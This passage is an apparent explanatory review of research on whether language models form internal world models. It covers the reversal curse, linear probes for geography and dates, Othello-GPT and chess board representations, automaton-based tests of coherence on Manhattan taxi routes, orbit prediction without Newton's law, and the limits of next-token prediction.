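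The recall process suggests why varied wording helps. If a person's university always follows the same sentence about their birthplace, the model can predict the university from that whole passage without associating it with the name. A question that contains only the name then doesn't give the model enough information to recall the university. When the wording varies, the name becomes the most reliable clue to the university.

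Another part of the series from 2023 reports that models that could state facts still had trouble classifying or comparing them unless they first wrote the facts out in a chain of thought.

What a model learns from a sentence also depends on the sentence's order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each description applied to only one person. When they then gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than random words.

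This fits the way training attaches properties to a name. Predicting the film after "Daphne Barrington" teaches the model to add the film to the hidden state for her name, but does not teach it to add her name to the hidden state for the film. The problem concerns facts stored in the parameters; if the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to retrieve the name when it reaches the film.

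*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of whether models can reverse a fact has to use a valid reversal. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" implies that Paris contains the Eiffel Tower, not that Paris is in the Eiffel Tower. Models probably know this famous fact both ways because people write about it in both directions. Most facts appear in text much less often, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that this is why models still have trouble reversing facts even after training on trillions of tokens.

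The problem depends partly on the training task. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which made them much better at reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, was less affected than models trained only on the next token.

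### Is there a map?

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tests whether models learn something like a map and a timeline. A model could store the separate facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome without representing how far apart they are. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 base models the names of places, people, works and events, and trained linear probes to predict each name's coordinates or date from the hidden state at the end of the name. The table gives the R² (the share of variation explained) on names the probes were not trained on.

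| Names | Number | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

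More complex probes did little better. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference either, so the model seems to add this information whenever it processes a name.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. If hidden states record only which country a place is in, a linear probe can learn the average coordinates of each country and still score well. They therefore left out whole countries when training the probes. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not at the right coordinates. The researchers called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography.

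They also ran a few small tests of whether the model uses this information. When they held the output of one neuron that tracked release dates at a fixed value in the 7B model, the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting a location neuron to zero increased the loss most on words such as "Europe" in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model therefore uses some information about time and place, but the second result doesn't show that it uses coordinates, because a neuron that records only broad regions could have the same effect.

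### What word associations can explain

Places near each other tend to appear in text with similar words, because they share languages, institutions and weather. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which such statistics are enough for a linear probe to read coordinates and years. The paper also describes word vectors built from Wikipedia without any data on how often the names of months appear together. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry information about the seasons.

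In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this explanation on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He replaced the hidden states with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. For names with several words, he averaged the word vectors. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people that share a name. The table covers names that have an article vector.

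| Source of the numbers | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Fixed associations therefore account for much of the probes' success. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because the model has to identify which place or person a name refers to, and because Gurnee and Tegmark drew much of their data from Wikipedia. Llama 2 is still far more precise about places than the article vectors are.

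A model can get a high R² on this data mainly by identifying each place's country. Always guessing the average location of a place's country would score 0.96, higher than Llama 2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

One of Barenholtz's further tests is more favourable to the model. When he removed everything in the hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could explain, they fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore contains some local geography that simple word statistics don't account for, at least as far as his linear method could detect.

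But when Barenholtz left out whole continents, the probes did worse than guessing the average location, for both Llama 2 and the static vectors. This result fits Gurnee and Tegmark's partial success with missing countries, since a missing country usually has neighbours in the probe's training data. It is hard to reconcile with a single world map that a linear probe can read everywhere. The largest model Barenholtz tested had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

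Word associations still contain information about the world, because a place's location affects how people write about it. But these probes don't show whether the model can use that information as a map, for example to compare distances. Barenholtz suggests testing places whose true location differs from what their names suggest. Paris, Texas, would be one example.

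## Does a model trained only on game moves represent the board?

Board games avoid the problem that word associations cause for probes of geography. A game transcript lists only moves, but which moves are legal depends on the position of the pieces. Researchers can also compute the exact position after every move and compare it with the model's hidden states.

Most of this work uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In the diagram below, letters label the rows and numbers label the columns. Black has opened at C5, which turned the white disc on D5 black. The asterisks mark White's three legal replies.

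```
     3  4  5  6
C    .  *  B  *
D    .  B  B  .
E    .  W  B  *
F    .  .  .  .
```

Suppose the transcript of an Othello game so far is the single token `C5`. C6 is now a legal move only because the disc on D5 changed colour, which the transcript doesn't mention. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, legality depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the last move. Models trained on grid walks could find the walker's position by averaging the moves, but averaging can't reconstruct an Othello board, because a disc can change colour many times and each change depends on the discs around it at that moment.

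### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue Othello transcripts. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The researchers gave it no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

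In random games, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, which is 1/3 for each of White's replies in the diagram. The researchers tested how often the model's top prediction was illegal in games it had not trained on. This happened 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model on 20 million games, leaving out the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. On sequences missing from its training data, this model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

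They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. An untrained network still preserves some information about the moves, so if the probes had been working out the board by themselves, they should have done much better on that network.

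To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers changed one square at a time. They ran the model on part of a game, then repeatedly adjusted the hidden state *h* at the last move by

```
h ← h − α ∂L/∂h
```

where L is the probe's loss for the board they wanted and α sets the size of each adjustment. This pushes the hidden state towards one that the probe reads as the new board. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also bring in information from earlier moves, which the edit had not changed. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

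If we turned D5 white again in the diagram, C6 would become illegal, and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. For each new board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues compared the model's N most likely moves with the legal ones, counting wrong moves and missing moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

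This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board. The probes were trained only on the contents of squares, so the edits did not specify which moves should become legal. The unreachable positions also tested the model's moves on boards that could not have occurred in its training games.

### Why the first linear probes failed

In the original study, linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes did badly because they were trained to label discs as black or white, whereas the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent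 ("yours").

These descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let *owner* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", *turn* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and *colour* be +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

```
colour = owner × turn
```

A linear probe's output has the form a·owner + b·turn + c. For a black disc, owner and turn are both +1 or both −1, and the outputs for these two cases average to c. For a white disc, one is +1 and the other is −1, and the outputs for those two cases also average to c. So no choice of weights can separate black from white in both players' turns. The probe still does better than guessing because it can recognise empty squares.

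With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 98.7% for the nonlinear probe with the old labels. Interventions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state at every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

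Coding the board this way suits the game because a legal move needs a line of "yours" that ends in "mine", whichever player is moving. The model therefore needs only one set of checks instead of separate sets for Black and White. Some of its attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates the current player's moves from the opponent's.

A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong description of the domain. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) raises the same issue for a transformer trained on Sudoku. The rules of Sudoku constrain groups of cells, and the paper describes a representation organised by those groups, whereas earlier work on board games described square-by-square representations.

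The Othello result has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, criticised the earlier probing methods and used their own to test seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They also concluded that the models learn the layout of the board.

### Chess games between real people

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, presents Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration that language models represent more than tokens. But Othello-GPT learned from 20 million random games in a small world with exact rules, which is very different from ordinary text. The version trained on championship games was less accurate, with probe errors of at least 9.4%, possibly because people choose moves strategically or because there were far fewer games.

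Karvonen (2024) tested this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* by training two transformers to predict transcripts of 16 million chess games, one character at a time. People had played the games online. The figures in brackets are for untrained networks, except in the last row, where they are for the trained model without the edit.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
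|---|---|---|
| Moves that are legal | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Squares a linear probe reads correctly | 99.1% (75.0%) | 99.6% (74.7%) |
| Players a linear probe correctly classifies as weak or strong | 88.6% (70.2%) | 90.5% (69.3%) |
| Moves that are legal after erasing a piece | 90.4% (41.0%) | 92.0% (40.5%) |

For the last row, Karvonen took the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. He then checked whether the model's moves were legal on a board with the piece removed. Before the edit, most were illegal, typically because the model still moved the missing piece. The edit corrected most of these illegal moves but was less precise than the Othello edits, and in one example it also made the probe's readings of other pawns less clear. A large number of human games is therefore enough for a model to learn the board, at least in chess.

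The third row concerns the players' strength, as measured by Elo rating, rather than the state of the board. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, even though the transcripts didn't include ratings. Estimating a player's strength helps predict the next move because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position. This is a small, measurable case of Sutskever's claim that predicting text involves learning about the people who produced it.

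Karvonen also calculated the difference between the model's average hidden states in strong players' games and in weak players' games. He added or subtracted this difference, or a similar direction from the probe, to change how well the model played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Subtracting the direction reduced the 16-layer model's win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the rate only to 72.3%. When games began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. A model's ordinary output can therefore understate its ability, and a model of code might follow careless code with more careless code for a similar reason.

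### One procedure or many local rules?

These experiments show that the models represent the board and use it, but not how they compute it. A person or an ordinary program would keep a copy of the board and update it after every move:

```
for each of the 8 directions from the new disc:
    follow the opponent's discs until they end
    if the next square holds the mover's disc:
        flip the opponent's discs in between
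```

Othello-GPT can't compute the board by updating it move by move through a whole game, because attention at each layer can use only what the previous layer computed at earlier moves. If layer 5 finishes the board for move 10, layer 6 is the first that can use it to compute the board for move 11. Nanda and colleagues note that updating recursively through a full game would take 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight.

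Lin and colleagues propose an alternative in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024. Their best guess is that the model combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They traced one of these to a neuron in an early feed-forward block:

```
if   the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied
then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours"
```

The rule makes sense because A4 is on the edge of the board. If the opponent has just played there and the next two squares in the column are occupied, the move may well have trapped those discs against one on D4. But the move could have been legal because it trapped discs along a different line, leaving the column unchanged. When the rule is wrong, later layers usually have to correct the result. Unlike a general procedure, the neuron does not apply the rule elsewhere on the board.

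The report found similar specialisation in how the model chooses moves. In Othello, 1,036 line patterns can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average, so other parts of the network must contribute to the same prediction.

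Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the model uses more than one method to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Most squares are full by then and the empty ones are more likely to be legal, so simpler checks may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the model seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

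The local-rules account is compatible with Othello-GPT having an internal model of the board. The disagreement is about how general its knowledge of the rules is. A similar question for programming languages is whether a model has learned one rule for assignment or separate rules for many common kinds of assignment statement.

The word "heuristics" may also make the method sound worse than it is. A complete enough set of local rules would give the same answers as the general procedure, and one commenter on Lin and colleagues' report found it plausible that the method is close to optimal for a network with this design. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on an Othello model with a single layer, which can't apply a sequence of updates. But Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, enough for a similar model to learn chess, so it can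 store many special cases. A smaller network might have to find more general rules.

### Has newer work settled it?

Successful edits to the board do not distinguish between the two accounts, because a model could use the board to choose moves regardless of how it computed that board. Evidence about the computation is more useful. A general procedure should use the same components wherever a pattern occurs, but Lin and colleagues' neuron works in only one place. They also found that the probe's estimate for a square often rises and falls across the early layers. We would expect this if the model were adding up individually unreliable rules, although a procedure that refines its answer gradually could also produce it.

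A more demanding test is to replace parts of the network with written rules and see whether it still works. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the neurons that the trees described well with those trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, performance dropped sharply.

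Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, this cut the probability of the corresponding move to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but because the overall effect was small, the researchers concluded that they were missing other mechanisms.

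More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short rule. Those neurons could still follow longer rules rather than a general procedure, because a rule with five conditions would be too long for the trees. But Singh and colleagues point to one mechanism that seems more general. It consists of circuits, described in Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, that carry changes in disc ownership from one move to later ones.

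*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single models on two games with different rules. One variant has the same opening position and the same test for a legal move as standard Othello, but a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs in a line, so the same transcript can lead to different boards. Probes trained on one game were nearly as effective for editing the model's representation of the board in the other, which suggests that the model did not learn a separate representation for each game.

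A small circuit, mainly in layers 4 and 5, determines which game's rules the model applies. The researchers tested it on transcripts valid in both games, measuring the probability the model gave to next moves legal in only one of them. Standard Othello's moves received 0.48 of that probability. Pushing the circuit in one direction raised this share to 0.68, and pushing it in the other lowered it to 0.01. The model thus keeps much of its representation of the board separate from the choice of rules, which is more organised than having an unrelated collection of rules for each game. The experiment does not show whether the model computes either board with a general procedure.

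Pairing standard Othello with a second variant also shows how training determines what a model tracks. In this variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and the rule for legal moves is much looser. Of 20 million random games of this kind, only about 19 would still be valid standard Othello after ten moves, so keeping track of both boards would almost never have lowered the loss. On longer transcripts that fit both games, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%.

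This newer work is evidence that local rules explain much of how Othello-GPT chooses its moves, but it does not establish how general the model's method for updating the board is. Lin and colleagues suggest studying the rare positions where the model's top prediction is illegal. If the model relies on a collection of local rules, those errors should occur mostly in unusual positions that the rules handle badly.

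## Can a model predict well and still have the world wrong?

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has an internal model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple version of Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

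A model that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence has provably recovered all the rules. But a model can be nearly right about next tokens and still miss many of the rules, because two positions can allow the same next tokens now and differ only in what they allow much later.

### Two tests from the theory of automata

A finite automaton is a set of states, with rules for which tokens are legal in each state and which state each token leads to. According to a classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states of an automaton without redundant states differ in which continuations they allow. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests that need only a model's output probabilities:

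- **Compression:** after two sequences that lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations.
- **Distinction:** after two sequences that lead to different states, it should accept different ones, and the right ones.

A language model gives every token some probability, so the tests need a threshold for deciding which continuations the model accepts. In the main results, a model accepts a continuation if every token in the continuation has a probability above 0.01.

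The following street map is an automaton with three states, A, B and C. Two streets, N and E, lead from A to B, and two more lead from B to C, where every route ends.

```
A ── N or E ──> B ── N or E ──> C
```

Suppose a model accepts every legal route from A except E followed by N. Its most likely next turn is always legal, so it passes the usual test.

The compression test compares the routes N and E, which both lead to B. After N, the model accepts either N or E as the next move, but after E it accepts only E. It scores 0 for this pair because it treats one place as two.

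For distinction, we can compare A, before any move, with B, after the move E. Both allow N and E, so no single move distinguishes them. The shortest continuations that are legal from A but not from B are NN, NE, EN and EE. The model accepts three of these at A and rejects them at B, but it wrongly rejects EN at A, so its recall is 3/4. Precision is the fraction of the model's own distinctions that are correct. The shortest continuations it accepts at A but not at B are N and EE. N is legal at both, so only EE is a real difference and precision is 1/2.

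A model that always accepted both N and E would get a perfect compression score at B but a distinction recall of 0. The Connect-4 model has the same problem on a larger scale.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, without naming the intersections in between. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on "noisy" shortest routes that imitate changing traffic, and on random walks.

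The models navigate well. For pairs of places not in the training data, the shortest-path model produced the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection from the hidden states most of the time. But the models' compression and distinction scores are much worse.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
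|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To show what the errors look like, the researchers drew a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model, adding false streets only when a route was impossible on real ones. The map includes streets that leave an intersection in one direction but run in another, and many that would have to pass over other streets. About 20% of the routes were invalid, a higher rate than on the usual test pairs, because the researchers chose the start and end points at random. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips by a model with the right map can't fully explain the errors.

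They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that still reached the destination legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

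Unlike a driver with a street map, the models trained on shortest routes usually can't recover from a wrong turn, even though a probe can decode their current location from their activations.

### Does richer data repair the map?

The random-walk model mostly handled detours, still completing 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced. It had more parameters than the shortest-path model and far more training data (91 million routes against 2.9 million). But the noisy-route model was as large as the random-walk model and was trained on 31 million routes, and it did no better than the shortest-path model. The variety of routes therefore seems to matter more than their number or the size of the model.

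The low distinction scores for the models trained on shortest routes are also weaker evidence against them than they seem. Shortest routes leave out legal turns that waste time, so even a perfect predictor of those routes would give such turns almost no probability. It would therefore reject many of the continuations that the distinction test checks for. These models learned to predict efficient routes, as their training rewarded, rather than learning the whole map.

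The random-walk model is a fairer test, and its compression score of 0.50 is a real weakness, though the compression metric is strict. For each pair of sequences, the researchers sampled 30 complete routes after one sequence, and the pair failed if the model gave any turn in those routes a probability below the threshold after the other. The scores also depend on the threshold. In a smaller set of tests with a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk model scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. At a threshold of 0.000001, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, which is true by their definition, but at 0.0001 the incoherence is fairly small.

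The same pattern appears in Othello. Othello-GPT scored at least 0.98 on all three measures when trained on random games, but 0.00 for compression when trained on championship games. Ordinary text is more like championship games and shortest routes, because people write with a purpose and leave out most of what the rules allow. A model trained on published code may have little evidence about legal programs that people have no reason to write.

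Vafa and colleagues also tested commercial chat models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

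### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's law of gravity explained those shapes and applied to other problems too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999.

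The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

```
F = G m₁ m₂ / r²
```

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the predicted forces were poor. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did lead the program to Newton's law.

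This comparison isn't quite even, because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly, and very little about that mass can be inferred from the list of positions. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. The missing information may explain part of the failure, but it doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, since the model could compute distance from the positions in the text.

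The result is good evidence that a model can predict orbits accurately without learning a law of gravity that it can apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence about what the original model contained, because further training may not use information the model already has. A model also doesn't need to calculate forces to predict the next position. If it fits the right ellipse and speed, as Kepler did, it can reach a very low loss.

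Vafa and colleagues suggest that models learn to distinguish states only as far as next-token prediction requires. When they trained Othello models further to output the board, the models often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. In another test, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained models on a few examples. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was no more likely to give the same label to two games with the same board than one that started from random parameters (0.70 against 0.71). A model can use the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning something else, so this result is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's board.

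### Meanings that a model encodes but doesn't use

A model can also build a suitable structure while reading a prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, or to points along a line, so "city" might be next to "wing". For grids, the prompt listed the word on each square that a random walk visited. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, all with public parameters. As the walk got longer, the hidden states for neighbouring words generally became more alike, and distances between hidden states came to match distances on the grid.

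When the models had to continue the walk directly, they reliably chose a neighbouring word. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to give the next word in their reply, after a few formatting tokens, they often failed. The hidden states matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so a worse representation can't explain the difference.

In a second task, the models had to work out a simple rule and apply it. After the walk, the prompt gave about ten pairs of words in which the second was, say, two squares below the first, and then asked for the partner of a new word. The models with public parameters did badly, scoring around 40% at best on a 4 × 4 grid. For a rule of one square down, guessing any neighbour from the walk would already score 33%. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models scored above 75% on the 4 × 4 grid. The models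 could therefore often work out the rule, but had trouble applying it to a grid they had to infer.

The hidden states also matched the grid less well when the words appeared in the example pairs than in the walk. The experiment did not involve changing any hidden states, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether the model uses the map. Still, the large gap between the two versions of the task makes it hard to assume that the model can use a map just because its hidden states contain one.

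Writing out a chain of thought helped only partly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the most capable models in the study, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt listed the coordinates. The newest models tested are from 2025, and later ones may do better. A similar gap between encoding information and using it could contribute to errors when a prompt swaps the meanings of a programming language's operators.

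### Is next-token prediction at fault?

In principle, a model that predicts one token at a time can represent any probability distribution over texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A common objection is that errors build up as the model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. This objection assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where training fails to teach the model to do so.

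The task is to find a path through a graph in which several arms leave a central start point. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal. Here is a small example with two arms:

```
5 → 8 → 2 → 7
5 → 3 → 9 → 4        start 5, goal 4        answer: 5 3 9 4
```

The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one connection leads into each point. But during training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer. To predict 9 after 3, it only has to look up the one connection that leaves 3. This shortcut works for every step except the first, where the model has to choose between 8 and 3.

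Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more about finding the goal from the later steps. It learns very little from the first step, because getting that step right requires a whole chain of correct lookups, and a chain with one wrong lookup does no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the number of attempts needed to find the chain by trial and error grows exponentially with the length of the path.

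The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as chance, which is 50% for two arms and 20% for five. Even GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, did no better. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

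The networks were capable of the task, because they learned it when trained on the same answers written backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers have used the original failure as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. The success with reversed answers narrows that conclusion, because those networks also learned by next-token prediction, and the order of the text determined whether the easy method was available.

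### What changes when a model predicts several tokens?

Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the answer in the models' input with meaningless placeholder tokens, which removed the shortcut and forced the models to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The models then learned the task on some of the easier graphs, working back from the goal, but in most cases the task was too hard for them to fit even the training graphs.

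A more common form of multi-token prediction keeps the normal input and trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens from each hidden state. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried this on the shortest taxi routes. Their own variant also trains the model to predict the hidden state it will compute at a later token.

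| Training method | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Routes completed with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Eight tokens, with matching | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

The gains are small, and the first increase in compression is within the reported uncertainty. Distinction precision got worse. In the earlier taxi study, training on random walks made a much larger difference than either change to the objective.

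Zhong and colleagues explain why training a model to predict further ahead can blur real differences. Suppose the data contain the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. Since C and D both lead to E, training a model to predict E two steps ahead makes their representations more similar. In a simple linear model, this strengthened the connection from A to D, a move that never occurs in the data. In transformers trained on random graphs, predicting four tokens raised the probability of such illegal shortcuts from about 0.003% to a still tiny 0.01%, and the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5%.

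### Hiding the intermediate steps

A larger effect comes from changing what the model receives as input. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and actions that obey a rule, such as "left undoes right". They left 5% of the transitions out of training, choosing ones that follow from the rule and the remaining transitions. If left leads from state 2 to state 1, for instance, then right must lead from 1 to 2. They trained models on the same two-step paths in two ways:

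```
state 0, action, state 1, action  →  predict state 2
state 0, action, action           →  predict state 2
```

When the input included the intermediate state, the models learned every transition in the training data but did no better than chance on the transitions left out. Larger networks and longer training didn't help. When the intermediate state was hidden, accuracy on the left-out transitions averaged 96% for three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, two actions can be done in either order, or two actions together have the same effect as a third. With either method, the models failed to learn that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the starting state.

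The researchers found a related effect when they further trained pretrained language models on family relationships between renamed people. Some models received sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others received "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". On missing facts about grandparents, the first group scored about 1% and the second 73%. Both groups learned by next-token prediction, so the wording made the difference. The second wording makes the task easier because it comes close to stating the missing fact. In an artificial world, removing such near-statements from training cut accuracy from 92% to 50%, still far above the 0% for models that received the intermediate states.

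These results suggest that much of the problem comes from how the training text presents a process, rather than from next-token prediction alone. Source code usually lists operations without the program states in between, which may push a model to combine the operations. But the taxi texts also leave out the intersections, and the models trained on shortest routes still failed, so leaving out the states is not enough by itself.

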